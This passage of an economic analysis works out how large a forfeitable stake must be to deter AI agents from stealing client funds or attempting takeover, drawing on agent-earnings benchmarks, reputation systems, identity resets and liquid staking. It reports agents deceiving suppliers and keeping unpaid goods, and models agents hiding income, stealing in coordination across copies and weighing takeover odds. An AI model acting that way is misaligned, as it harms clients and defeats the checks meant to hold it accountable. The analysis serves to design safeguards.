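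The effect of losing the stake can also depend on when the agent needs the money. Suppose the prover is saving for a $2.5 million training run that can't begin until a new data centre opens in a year. It will have earned $3.65 million by then, so it can pay for the run even if it loses its $1 million stake. It would lose only what it would have done with the extra million, which may be very little if all its best ideas depend on the new prover. An agent with equally good uses for the extra million would still lose the full value of that money.

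### When delay costs more than the stake

An agent with a deadline can lose more than the dollar value of its stake. Suppose a rival team expects to settle a famous conjecture in 60 days. The prover could settle it first by spending $1 million on computing immediately, and it values doing so as highly as the theorems it could normally prove with $5 million. The client is about to return the prover's $1 million stake, and the prover will earn another $600,000 over the 60 days.

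If the agent gets the stake back, it settles the conjecture and spends its earnings on other theorems, which together are worth $5.6 million. If it forfeits the stake, it has only the $600,000. Forfeiture therefore costs it $5 million, five times the stake, and its high income doesn't help because the money arrives too late.

The client gains this extra deterrence only by returning the stake on time. If the client holds the stake for 90 days, the prover misses its chance whether it behaves or not. A deadline can also make a small theft very tempting, because a prover that is $10,000 short of the $1 million could value the missing $10,000 at several million.

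Competition can make delay expensive even without a fixed deadline. For example, whoever invests in computing now might double its money each year for three years before rivals catch up. A prover that loses $1 million at the start would then end up $8 million behind, which is worth about $6 million today at a 10 per cent discount rate. This growth strengthens the stake's deterrent effect only against defections that bring something other than money, since stolen money would grow just as fast.

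### What agents earn now

The worked example assumes the prover earns far more than any experiment has shown an agent earning for itself. Published figures are easy to misread because some report real sales, while others report results from simulated businesses or the prices of jobs nobody paid the agent to do. Some also leave out computing costs. If the prover spends $6,000 on computing for every $10,000 it brings in, it needs 250 days rather than 100 to replace its stake.

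#### Real shops

The office shop in Project Vend sold to real customers and lost money when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it. Newer models and better tools made the second phase profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic found that the agent had become much better at finding stock and setting profitable prices, but that its tendency to please people still made it an easy target for staff who tried to exploit it.

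Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a similar trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom in December 2025. The agent started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. An agent that customers can talk out of its money may take a long time to replace a stake, even if it understands business well.

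#### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers go out of business or try to cheat it, and customers demand refunds. Its score is its final bank balance. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000.

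Astra gained an average of about $41 a day. At that rate, it would take more than two and a half years to replace a $40,000 stake. A hundred copies, each with its own machine, could do it in ten days if sales per machine didn't fall. But each copy would need $500 to start, or $50,000 in total, and the agent has just lost $40,000. An agent that has to buy stock or computing before it can earn may therefore recover much more slowly than its past income suggests.

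How much of the $41 would be left after computing costs is unclear. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model writes), and Andon Labs charts the cost of these tokens at each provider's prices separately from the balance. However, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, lists a token cost of $100 per million among the model's instructions. If the simulation deducts that charge, the balance already accounts for $6,000 to $10,000 of notional computing costs, and subtracting the provider's bill as well would count the computing twice.

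Some of the simulated income also came from dishonesty. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, close to Astra, but it kept goods it hadn't paid for, and the other two models deceived suppliers too. An honest agent might earn less, and one that has already forfeited a stake might cheat people to recover the money.

#### Hypothetical freelance work

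*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, in fields including design, video, architecture and data analysis, for which professionals had charged a total of $143,991. Human judges compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. If so, the agent got credit for what the professional had charged, though no one paid the agent. The best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 per cent of the projects and earned $1,720 in credit. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned $210.

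By July 2026, the highest completion rate was 15.8 per cent, or about 38 of 240 projects, which Claude Fable 5 reached in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Those 38 projects would be worth roughly $10,900 at the average value of the jobs Manus completed, or $22,800 at the average for the whole set. But Fable 5 had a computing budget of up to $150 a project, or $36,000 in total, so it could have lost money by attempting them all. If it had known in advance which 38 it could complete, it would have spent at most $5,700 and made a profit.

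These projects also leave out finding and dealing with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026) think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could do a whole job (*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). In November 2026, Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

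#### Stealing it back

An agent might be able to steal money faster than it can earn it. In December 2025, Anthropic published a study of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Its researchers tested models on simulated copies of contracts that people had already attacked. Three models together found ways to take $4.6 million from contracts attacked after the models' training data ended. When two models searched 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, they found only $3,694 to take, and running one of the models, GPT-5, cost $3,476.

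The $4.6 million shows how much money was exposed to such attacks, but other people had already found those weaknesses. The second result is a better guide to income, and GPT-5 made $218 there after computing costs. Newer models may do much better, so an assessor should check for recent results before assuming that theft would earn little.

### Stakes that keep pace with earnings

A stake fixed in dollars matters less to an agent with logarithmic utility as the agent's income grows. For example, two agents might each have no savings besides a $40,000 stake and expect their income to last indefinitely. Forfeiture would lower utility by about 0.24 for the one that earns $15,000 a year, but by only 0.001 for the one that earns $10,000 a day. The stake matters equally to a risk-neutral agent at any income, although clients will probably trust a more capable agent with larger sums.

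A client could instead set the stake at k times the agent's yearly income, Y. If d is the discount rate, the agent's future earnings are worth Y/d, and forfeiture costs it

ln[(Y/d + kY)/(Y/d)] = ln(1 + kd).

Income cancels out, so a stake indexed to income matters just as much however fast the agent earns. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, the loss from forfeiting one year's income is always 0.095. To raise the loss to 0.69, as it is for the agent with $2 million and no income, the client would have to demand a stake of ten years' income. Few agents could post that much, so indexing can stop a stake from weakening as income grows, but it won't make the stake strong for most agents.

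The rule also depends on how the client measures income. If the agent's earnings double every six months, its total over the past year is only about 54 per cent of what it would earn in a year at its present rate. Scaling the past 90 days up to a full year gives 85 per cent, but it also makes it easier for the agent to reduce its stake by lowering its income for one quarter. The agent might turn down work before an assessment, delay its invoices or send payments to another copy of itself.

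Testing what the agent could earn wouldn't necessarily solve this. Claude Fable 5.2 placed only 12th on Vending-Bench 2, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It identified the run as a test and flagged failed suppliers and customer complaints as possible traps. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Nothing suggests it was trying to look poor, but its score could still lead a client to ask for too small a stake.

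| Rule for setting the stake | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raise it by a fixed percentage each year | Needs no information from the agent | Earnings can jump when a new model arrives |
| A multiple of recent income | Follows the agent's actual earnings | The agent can hide or postpone income |
| A share of total wealth | Counts savings as well | The client has to find every account, and future income doesn't count |
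| Hold back part of each payment | Grows with the work, and needs no money up front | Almost nothing is at stake at the beginning |
| A multiple of the funds entrusted to the agent | Follows what the agent could steal | Ignores defections that bring more than those funds |

Yearly increases in the stake would have had difficulty keeping up with agents' earning ability recently. The best average balance on Vending-Bench 2 rose from about $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to about $15,500 for GPT-6 Astra in September. Withholding part of each payment works better with an agent that has no savings. Builders' clients commonly keep 5 or 10 per cent of each payment until the job is finished. But withholding doesn't account for anything the agent earns from other clients.

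A client that worries only about theft can ignore the agent's income and base the stake on the funds it hands over, since deterring the same theft takes about the same stake whether the agent earns quickly or slowly. Income matters if the client also hopes to deter a takeover by an agent that becomes less sensitive to losses as it gets richer. The client could then calculate both stakes and require the larger.

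## Adding lost earnings, market access and reputation

When a client catches the theorem prover stealing, the prover may lose its customers as well as its stake. Suppose it earns $1,000 a day after costs and could have continued indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, that income is worth $3.65 million today, about 90 times as much as a $40,000 stake. But if the prover can go back to work the next morning under another name, it may lose almost none of this income.

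An agent's continuation value is the present value of what it would earn in future by keeping to the agreement. Let L be the amount of this value that the agent loses if the client catches it. A thief who gets away with it keeps its customers, so L belongs on the same side of the standard condition as the stake:

q(S + L) > (1 − q)G.

With a gain of $10,000 and a one-in-five chance of detection, S and L together have to exceed $40,000. If L is $30,000, the client can ask for a stake of a little over $10,000. If L is above $40,000, the client doesn't need a stake.

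The condition assumes that everybody hears about the theft when the client does. A client might keep quiet out of embarrassment, and then the agent loses only its stake. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the news gets out, L should count for half. The agent can also lose customers but keep its stake, if they leave because of a suspicion that would never justify taking it.

### Why the work has to pay well

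Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied markets in which no court enforces promises about quality. They assumed that customers immediately tell one another about a firm that cheats and never buy from it again. Even the threat of losing all its customers doesn't keep a firm honest at the ordinary competitive price, because a firm that charges that price earns no more than it could elsewhere and so loses nothing when they leave.

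The firm stays honest only if customers pay a premium and the present value of future premiums is greater than the one-off gain from cheating. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, with one-year periods, honesty is more profitable as long as a year's profit from cheating is less than 11 times a year's profit from honest work. Klein and Leffler credit the basic idea to Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because people trusted them with precious metals.

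An assessor should therefore count only what the agent earns above its next best option. If the prover could still make $800 a day from customers who never check its record, it would lose $200 a day, and the $3.65 million would fall to $730,000.

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, applied similar reasoning to employees. If a worker who loses a job for shirking can immediately find another at the same wage, dismissal is no penalty and everyone shirks. Firms respond by raising wages. At higher wages they hire fewer people, so a dismissed worker spends some time unemployed, and the prospect of unemployment deters shirking.

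Their equations can be rearranged to give the loss from dismissal:

L = Y/(d + a + b).

Y is how much better off per year a worker is with a job than without one, d is the discount rate, a is the rate at which unemployed workers find jobs, and b is the rate at which workers leave for unrelated reasons. Shapiro and Stiglitz remark that someone who will have to leave anyway "might as well cheat on the firm". For an AI agent, a is the rate at which it regains its trade after a theft, and b is the rate at which somebody retires it.

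Future pay also deters theft less if the agent doubts it will be paid. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that wages that rise with length of service work like a bond. Such wages also give the employer a reason to dismiss workers just before the well-paid years begin. An agent that expects a client to dismiss it this way has less to lose by stealing now.

### How long the earnings would have lasted

If the loss of earnings lasts for a fixed time of T years, its present value is

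L = (Y/d) × (1 − e^(−dT)).

The prover earns $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The table shows how L depends on what ends the loss, assuming a one-in-five chance of detection.

| What ends the loss | L | L alone deters thefts below | Stake needed against a $100,000 theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the prover would have worked for ever | $3.65 million | $912,500 | None |
| The prover's model would have retired after a year | $347,000 | $87,000 | $53,000 |
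| A new identity restores its trade after 30 days | $30,000 | $7,500 | $370,000 |

An AI agent with a long-term goal may be patient, but patience greatly raises L only if the agent would otherwise have kept working for many years. If the prover discounts the future at 1 per cent instead of 10, L rises to $36.5 million in the first row. In the second row it rises only to $363,000, because the prover can't lose income from years in which it would not have been working.

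Earnings after retirement still matter to the prover if a successor with the same goal will collect them. Suppose the operator installs a new model every year, and each one takes over the old one's name, customers and savings. If every successor wants to prove theorems, L is $3.65 million again. If each has a 50 per cent chance of keeping the goal, and the goal never returns once a successor lacks it, L is about $634,000. A successor that inherits the customers but spends the profits on something else adds nothing to L.

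Models have often stayed in service for between a few months and two years. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to developers in February 2025 and withdrew it from its developer platform that July. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026. Two older models are a poor basis for an average, so an assessor should look up the retirement date the developer has announced for the agent's own model. The operator may switch to a better model long before then. An agent that runs on a freely downloadable model could last longer, because the developer can't withdraw the model, but only if somebody keeps paying for the computing.

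L falls as the prover nears an announced retirement date. With ten days left, L is only $10,000, and the client needs a stake of $30,000 to deter the same $10,000 theft. A client who accepted a small stake because the prover had a year of work left should ask for more as the date approaches.

#### Lost earnings and takeovers

Lost earnings can matter even more when the agent is considering a takeover, because a failed attempt would probably end its career. We saw that if a prover with logarithmic utility earns $10,000 a day and would keep that income after a failed attempt, a $1 million stake deters it only if its chance of success is below 0.18 per cent. If failure would leave it with $1,000 and no income, the limit rises to about 42 per cent. For a risk-neutral prover, the limit rises only from one in 100 million to about one in 2.7 million. Both higher limits assume that the income would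 otherwise have lasted for ever.

### Starting again under a new name

In an identity reset, an agent abandons a name with a bad record and re-enters the market under a new one. Klein and Leffler assumed this could not happen. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked what happens when a reset is free.

In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate. Two cooperators get 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 and leaves the other with −1, and two cheats get nothing. Everyone can look up what a name has done before. If names were permanent, players could deter cheating by refusing to cooperate with a cheat in the next round, provided that players are at least as likely to stay for that round as to leave. But if new names are free, a cheat can come back as a newcomer, and everybody cooperates with it.

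Established players can prevent this by treating all newcomers badly for a while. A player who has already been through that period then has a reason to keep its name. This is unfair to honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick prove that nothing else works much better in a large group where a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes. For the prover, that period might be 30 days without paying customers, which is where the $30,000 in the table comes from.

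They also consider an entry fee for each new name, which sets a minimum for L but excludes honest players who can't afford it. Another option is a certificate that gives each person one name per market without revealing who the person is. It is unclear how this would work for AI agents. If every copy of an agent could get one, an operator could create as many names as it wanted by copying the agent, so the certificate would have to belong to the operator.

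#### A market for agents' reputations

AI agents already have a public system of names and ratings under ERC-8004, a technical standard proposed in August 2025 for programs on Ethereum and similar blockchains. It gives each agent a transferable token as its identity and lets clients publish ratings of the agent. A third part of the standard, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet running on the main networks in May 2026. A companion standard, ERC-8183, holds the payment for a job in escrow until an evaluator decides whether the agent or the client should get it. This stops an agent from taking the fee without doing the work, but it doesn't protect other money that the client hands over for the job.

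In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3 to 15 per cent, depending on the chain, had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains.

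Ratings are this easy to manipulate because the system accepts almost any number as a score and can report a simple average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Xiong and colleagues also flagged 59 to 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the chain, as part of coordinated groups of fake accounts. After they removed these reviewers, 87 per cent of rated agents on Base, one of the chains, had no valid ratings left.

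A thief that can buy a convincing record for a few cents loses very little when it forfeits its old one, at least among clients who trust the raw scores. Cheap sabotage also reduces L. If a rival can ruin the prover's record at any time, the prover may lose its customers even if it behaves, so the threat of losing them for stealing deters it less. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's formula, such sabotage raises b, just as early retirement does.

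### When a better reputation makes theft more tempting

An agent with a good reputation has more business to lose, but clients also trust it with more money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) works out which effect is stronger. Its main application is markets built on ERC-8004 and ERC-8183.

Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the agent's reputation. The level, F, is how good its ratings are, and the maturity, M, is how long a record supports them. How much money clients entrust to the agent each period depends on both. In the baseline version, it is proportional to √(F × M), so an agent with F = 0.9 attracts three times as much money with a maturity of 0.9 as with a maturity of 0.1.

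In each period the agent either works honestly or steals. If it works honestly, it earns a fee of 6 per cent of the money entrusted to it. Careful work costs more but improves its future ratings. If it steals, it gets 70 per cent of the money, then pays a fixed cost and starts again with F and M both at 0.01.

Suppose a perfect reputation attracts $100,000 per period, so that starting again costs $5,000 and a new name attracts $1,000. Suppose also that money in the next period is worth 90 per cent as much as money now. The arithmetic is simplest if reputations change so slowly that we can treat them as fixed.

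| Money entrusted per period | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing once and starting again |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $18,000 | $16,540 |
| $50,000 | $30,000 | $30,540 |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | $65,540 |

The agent is honest while clients trust it with less than about $44,600, and steals once they trust it with more. Each extra dollar adds 70 cents to the value of theft but only 60 cents to the value of honesty (6 cents a period, for ever). If θ is the share that a thief can take, f the fee and β the value of next period's money relative to today's, temptation grows with reputation when

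θ > f/(1 − β).

If β is 0.95, each extra dollar adds $1.20 to the value of honesty, and a better reputation makes the agent less inclined to steal. At that β, the agent in the table would never steal.

A β of 0.9 roughly matches our discount rate of 10 per cent if a period lasts a year, which would suit an agent that looks after a client's savings for a yearly fee. If the agent earned 6 per cent on the same money every week, each extra dollar of trust would be worth about $31 in fees, so reputation would be a very strong deterrent. A short working life can make reputation too weak to deter theft. With a weekly fee of 1 per cent, an extra dollar of trust is worth $5.20 to an agent that works for ever, but only 48 cents to one whose model lasts a year on average, which is less than the 70 cents it could steal.

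These results are least reliable when reputations change quickly. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model by computer, the simple rule predicted the agent's choices well if each period changed its reputation by about 0.1 per cent of the gap between old and new evidence. At 10 or 20 per cent, the predictions were noticeably worse, and temptation no longer always rose with reputation. They also let the market require a stake, which generally reduced the range of reputations at which theft paid, though locking up money makes honest work less profitable.

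#### Keeping the old name

An agent that steals doesn't need to change its name if clients will keep hiring it. Suppose F and M are both 0.9, and each new rating has a weight of one tenth in F. If a theft adds only a single rating of zero, F falls to 0.81 while M still rises slightly. Clients then entrust the agent with about $85,600, down from $90,000. If it started again under a new name, they would entrust it with $1,000.

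Gatta and colleagues conclude that a market deters theft better when it forces thieves to start again than when it lets them keep part of their reputation. A thief will take a new name or keep a damaged old one, whichever leaves it better off, so L is the smaller of the two losses. Both this conclusion and Friedman and Resnick's warning about new names follow from that choice.

### Agents with many copies

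Suppose 100 copies of the theorem prover each earn $1,000 a day, and one of them steals from a client. If clients keep a separate record for each copy, the thief loses up to 30 days' earnings, or $30,000. But the copies all want theorems and don't care which copy proves them. If the other 99 have time to spare, they can take over the thief's customers, so the group loses almost nothing. They could also let a copy about to retire do the stealing.

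If all the copies share one record, a single theft could cost them 30 days' trade each, or $3 million in total. That strongly deters an isolated theft of $10,000, but it is a weaker deterrent if the copies act together. If all 100 steal $10,000 on the same day, and the clients have a one-in-five chance of catching them all and otherwise catch none, S and L would have to exceed $4 million in total. The clients would then need a stake of over $10,000 from each copy, the same as if the copies had separate records.

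A shared record also works less well when copies have different goals. Klein and Leffler note that if customers can't tell sellers apart, a seller that cheats shares the cost with the others. A copy that cares only about its own theorems would count only $30,000 of the $3 million. In practice, a model's other copies may work for strangers under quite different instructions.

The innocent copies may suffer as well. If each of the 100 copies has a 1 per cent chance of a scandal in a given year, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one scandal that year. A copy has less reason to protect its reputation if it expects to lose it through another copy's misconduct.

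Clients may not even know which copies belong together. Xiong and colleagues found that the top 1 per cent of wallets on Ethereum held 58.5 per cent of the agents registered there. Some of these wallets belong to platforms that register agents for other people, so agents in the same wallet aren't necessarily controlled by the same party. An ERC-8004 registration can list the agent's identities on other blockchains, but nobody verifies the list. Agents' scores on different chains weren't significantly correlated, which suggests that a bad record on one chain often doesn't carry over to another.

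### Estimating L

An assessor can start with the agent's daily income after costs and subtract what it could still earn each day after a theft. The assessor can then multiply this daily loss by the number of days until the agent retires or the number it would need to win its customers back, whichever is smaller, and by the chance that other customers hear about the theft.

Suppose, for example, that the prover earns $1,000 a day and could still earn $300 of that from customers who never check its record. It would need 30 days to recover the other $700 a day, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the news spreads. L is then $700 × 30 × 0.5, or $10,500. To deter a $10,000 theft with a one-in-five chance of detection, the client should ask for a stake of more than $29,500. An assessor who assumed that the $1,000 a day would last for ever would have asked for no stake.

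Recovery time is usually the hardest part to estimate. The assessor could look at how quickly new agents with no record get similar work, or at what happened to agents that clients caught stealing. Prices also help if identities are for sale. If an established name with equally good ratings costs $2,000, the prover can't lose much more than $2,000 plus its earnings during the few days it takes to buy one and start work.

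Several things suggest that an estimate of L is too high:

- The agent's operator takes most of its income.
- Customers choose the agent because it is cheap and don't look at its ratings.
- Most of its ratings come from a few accounts, or from accounts that rate everything highly.
- Clients have caught it before, and its income soon recovered.
- It does most of its business with one client and plans to stop working for that client anyway.
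- Its income grew quickly when it started. An agent that built up its trade in a month can probably do so again.
- Its developer has announced a retirement date, but the estimate assumes a longer career.

If the assessor can't tell how quickly the agent could return under another name, the client should treat L as zero and ask for the full $40,000.

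## Subtracting what the agent gets back from locked funds

Suppose the theorem prover posts $1 million with a client. The client pays 3 per cent interest on the money, but the prover could have earned 10 per cent by investing it elsewhere, so its lock-up cost is $70,000 a year. An honest prover pays this cost too, so an assessor shouldn't add it to the penalty for theft. The prover loses the $1 million only if it steals and the client catches it.

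A locked stake is worth less to the prover than the same sum in hand. If the prover discounts the future at 10 per cent, the stake and its interest are worth $936,000 today if the client will return the stake in a year, and $570,000 if the client will return it in ten. If the client will never return it, the prover gets only the interest, which is worth $300,000. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the ten-year stake deters thefts of up to about $142,000, compared with $250,000 for a stake that the prover could collect at any time.

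A prover that is free to leave still pays the lock-up cost for as long as it stays, which reduces its continuation value. For the prover that earns $365,000 a year forever, the cost lowers that value from $3.65 million to $2.95 million. An assessor should deduct the cost from either the stake or the future earnings, not from both.

### When a larger stake makes honesty less attractive

If the client pays the prover only $50,000 a year, an honest prover would lose $20,000 a year and should refuse the deal. A thief that planned to steal in the first week would give up only about $1,350 before it acted. Such a large stake may therefore drive away honest agents and leave the client with those that hope to steal enough that losing the stake wouldn't deter them.

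Gatta and colleagues include lock-up cost in their model of reputation, where f is again the fee on each dollar entrusted to the agent. If clients entrust v dollars per period and require a stake of κ for each, and locking up a dollar costs the agent a per period, honest work brings in

fv − aκv.

A thief takes a share θ, as before, but always loses its stake. If R is the cost of starting again, and we ignore the future and the cost of careful work, theft pays better when

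[θ − f − κ(1 − a)]v > R.

The stake prevents this at every level of reputation if

κ > (θ − f − R/v\*)/(1 − a),

where v\* is what a perfect reputation attracts. In the earlier example, v\* was $100,000, θ was 0.7, f was 0.06 and R was $5,000. With no lock-up cost, the agent with a perfect reputation would have to stake $59,000. If a is 0.05, it would have to stake about $62,100. Gatta and colleagues call this a myopic threshold. An agent that expects valuable future business would usually need a smaller stake.

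The effect of lock-up is stranger when the agent considers the future. A thief loses each dollar of its stake once, but an honest agent pays a on that dollar in every period. If next period's money is worth β times today's, those payments are worth a/(1 − β) in total, which is more than a dollar when a is greater than 1 − β. For an agent that would go on stealing under each new name, a larger stake then raises the temptation to steal once

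v > βv₀/(a − (1 − β)),

where v₀ is what a new name attracts.

For example, suppose β is 0.97, a is 0.05, v₀ is $1,000 and starting again is free. A larger stake then raises the temptation to steal once clients entrust the agent with more than $48,500. If they entrust it with $100,000, honesty is worth about $107,000 more than theft if there is no stake, but only $90,000 more if the agent has to stake $50,000.

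The agent in this example remains honest, though. Gatta and colleagues show that, in their model, a larger stake never turns an honest agent into a thief when reputations hardly change from one period to the next. Here the stake also deters some theft at low reputations. Without a stake, the agent steals when clients entrust it with less than about $17,400, but a stake of half the entrusted money lowers that threshold to about $6,700.

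The condition a > 1 − β is also hard to meet. An agent that could invest any amount at 10 per cent would normally discount the future at 10 per cent, and then a could not exceed 1 − β. The condition is more likely to hold for a patient agent with a few excellent investments that it can't finance any other way.

The reassuring result assumes a is less than f, so honest work is always profitable. If the fee were 1 per cent and the lock-up cost 5 per cent, honest work would lose money with any stake above a fifth of the entrusted money. Gatta and colleagues call this "over-staking" and suggest it could be self-defeating, but leave it for future work.

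### Liquid staking

Ethereum relies on forfeitable stakes to keep its records trustworthy. Its validators, the computers that propose and check new entries, each lock up at least 32 ether (ETH), worth about $78,000 in late August 2026. If a validator provably breaks the rules, for example by signing two contradictory votes, the software automatically destroys some or all of its stake, a penalty called slashing.

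Owners of staked ether can't lend it or invest it elsewhere. *Split the Yield, Share the Risk* (2025) gives this lock-up cost as the reason for liquid staking, which works as follows:

1. An owner deposits ether in a pool.
2. The pool gives the owner a liquid staking token, a tradable claim on the deposit and its rewards.
3. The pool assigns the ether to operators, who run the validators.
4. The owner can sell the token or borrow against it while the ether stays locked.
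5. If Ethereum slashes a validator, the operator's bond pays first, if it has posted one. Any further loss reduces the value behind all the pool's tokens.

Whoever owns the tokens at the time of the slashing bears that further loss, even if they bought them the day before. Suppose the theorem prover is an operator that supplies $1 million of its own ether to a pool that requires a 5 per cent bond. The prover can sell the tokens that represent the other $950,000 and still control all the validators. If it then breaks the rules, it can lose at most $50,000 of its stake.

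#### What slashing costs

Ethereum usually destroys much less than the whole stake. Figment, a company that runs validators, explains the current rules in its guide *Beyond the Basics*. A slashed validator immediately loses 1/4096 of its balance. It then has to wait 36 days to leave, and loses about 0.05 ETH over that time in penalties for not voting. Halfway through the wait, it also loses a share of its balance equal to three times the share of all staked ether slashed at around the same time.

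| Share of all staked ether slashed | Loss for a 32 ETH validator | Value at $2,441 per ETH |
|---|---|---|
| One validator | 0.06 ETH | $140 |
| 1% | 1.02 ETH | $2,500 |
| 5% | 4.86 ETH | $11,900 |
| One third or more | 32 ETH | $78,100 |

A validator that breaks the rules alone loses about 0.2 per cent of its stake. A lone offence is usually an operator's mistake, while thousands at once may be an attack. The immediate penalty used to be 1 ETH, according to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*. When Ethereum's developers were considering much larger validators, *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* (mike and barnabé, 2023) proposed that this penalty should no longer grow in proportion to a validator's balance. Ethereum's rules punish only offences against Ethereum itself, so the prover wouldn't lose any staked ether for robbing a client unless another contract also put it at risk.

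#### Lido

Lido, the largest liquid staking pool, held 9.13 million ETH at the end of June 2026, or 21 per cent of all staked ether, according to Lido's *GOOSE-2026 & EGGs-2026 H1 Report* (2026). That was worth about $22 billion at the August price. Depositors receive 90 per cent of the rewards and operators about 4 per cent.

Lido chooses the operators that manage around 90 per cent of the ether in its main pool. Until July 2026, it relied mainly on their reputation to hold them to account, as The Defiant's *Lido unveils Curated Module v2 in Ethereum staking overhaul* (2026) reported. It now requires them to post bonds. Lido's *Curated Module v2 Overview* proposed that a professional operator post 11 ETH for its first validator key and 1 ETH for each further key. An operator with 1,000 validators of 32 ETH each would post 1,010 ETH, about 3 per cent of the ether it controls. Ethereum now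 allows validators of up to 2,048 ETH, and the same bond would be only about 0.05 per cent of the ether in 1,000 validators of that size.

A 3 per cent bond easily covers a small slashing. On 13 March 2026, Ethereum slashed six validators run by an operator in the part of Lido that anyone can join. The initial penalties totalled less than 0.047 ETH, and Lido expected a total below 1 ETH, which the operator's bond would cover, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Lido reports slashing incident but losses stay under 1 ETH* (2026). But if Ethereum slashes more than about 1 per cent of all staked ether at the same time, the penalty exceeds a 3 per cent bond and token holders pay the rest. The bond therefore protects them much better from mistakes than from a coordinated attack.

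### Formal models of liquid staking

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) whose interests differ from its own. *SoK* (2024), a survey of liquid staking, applies this idea to depositors and pools. A pool decides which operators get the ether, and might prefer profitable or convenient ones to safe ones.

Dordal i Carreras, Heesen and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Liquid Staking and the Control-Exposure Wedge*, work out how much deterrence is lost when an operator controls stake that it has sold. Suppose honest validators earn rewards of λ per unit of stake, and slashing would destroy a share γ of an attacker's stake. If we ignore any fall in the price of ether after an attack, ordinary staking deters an operator whose gain per unit of stake is below

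λ + γ.

An operator that stakes through a pool instead gives up a share τ of the rewards, keeps a fraction x of the stake as a bond, and sells tokens for the rest at full price. The pool deters it only if its gain per unit is below

(1 − τ)λ + min(γ, x).

In the paper's main illustration, λ is 9.5 per cent, τ is a half and γ is 45 per cent. With these values, ordinary staking deters attacks worth up to $545,000 for each $1 million staked. The limit falls to $122,500 with a bond of 7.5 per cent, which Lido required in December 2025 from operators it hadn't chosen itself.

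The pool spreads the uncovered loss over all its tokens, so buyers who suspect an attack have reason to lower their price only by each token's share of that loss. With the same numbers, buyers who are certain that the attacker will attack should still pay 96 per cent of full price if it operates a tenth of the pool's ether, and about 59 per cent if it operates the entire pool. The price of tokens therefore does little to deter an operator in a large pool. Because it is a price in ether, it also doesn't reflect the harm that an attack does to everyone else who owns ether.

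A pool that charges fees has its own reason to prevent attacks, since it earns more when more honest operators join. But bonds alone may not be enough to prevent them. An attacker needs a larger stake to succeed when many honest operators join, so attacks are unlikely and honest operators stay. If few join, attacks are cheaper, which keeps honest operators away. Dordal i Carreras and colleagues find that the same bond can sometimes support either outcome, so they also recommend other measures, such as screening operators and holding reserves.

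### Borrowed, insured and hedged stakes

An agent can shift most of the risk of losing its stake to a lender, even without a liquid staking token. Suppose the theorem prover has a $1 million claim on its client for the return of its stake. It borrows $900,000 against the claim, and the lender can collect only from that claim. If the client takes the whole stake, the lender gets nothing and the prover keeps the $900,000, so the prover loses only $100,000.

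The loan makes no difference if the client takes only $50,000, because the claim is then still worth $950,000. The prover will repay the loan to get the claim back, so it bears the full $50,000 loss. Borrowing weakens a stake only when the forfeiture is larger than the part the agent hasn't borrowed against.

If the lender can also pursue the prover's other assets, the prover stands to lose the full $1 million, but only if it has some that the lender can find. A prover that has spent the $900,000 on computing time may have nothing left to seize. *Why Stake When You Can Borrow?* (2020), an early formal model of borrowing by validators, similarly distinguishes a slashing that lets the borrower keep its loan from one that causes a default.

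Insurance has the same effect. If an insurer would pay the prover $800,000 after a forfeiture, the prover would lose only $200,000. Insurers usually refuse to pay for deliberate misconduct, but a policy that pays out automatically after any slashing would cover theft as well as mistakes.

An agent can also take a short position on the token it stakes, which pays it if the token's price falls. Suppose the prover stakes $1 million of a token and holds a short position that would gain $700,000 if a slashing made the token worthless. Its net loss would then be $300,000. But if the client seizes the prover's tokens and their price stays the same, the short position gains nothing.

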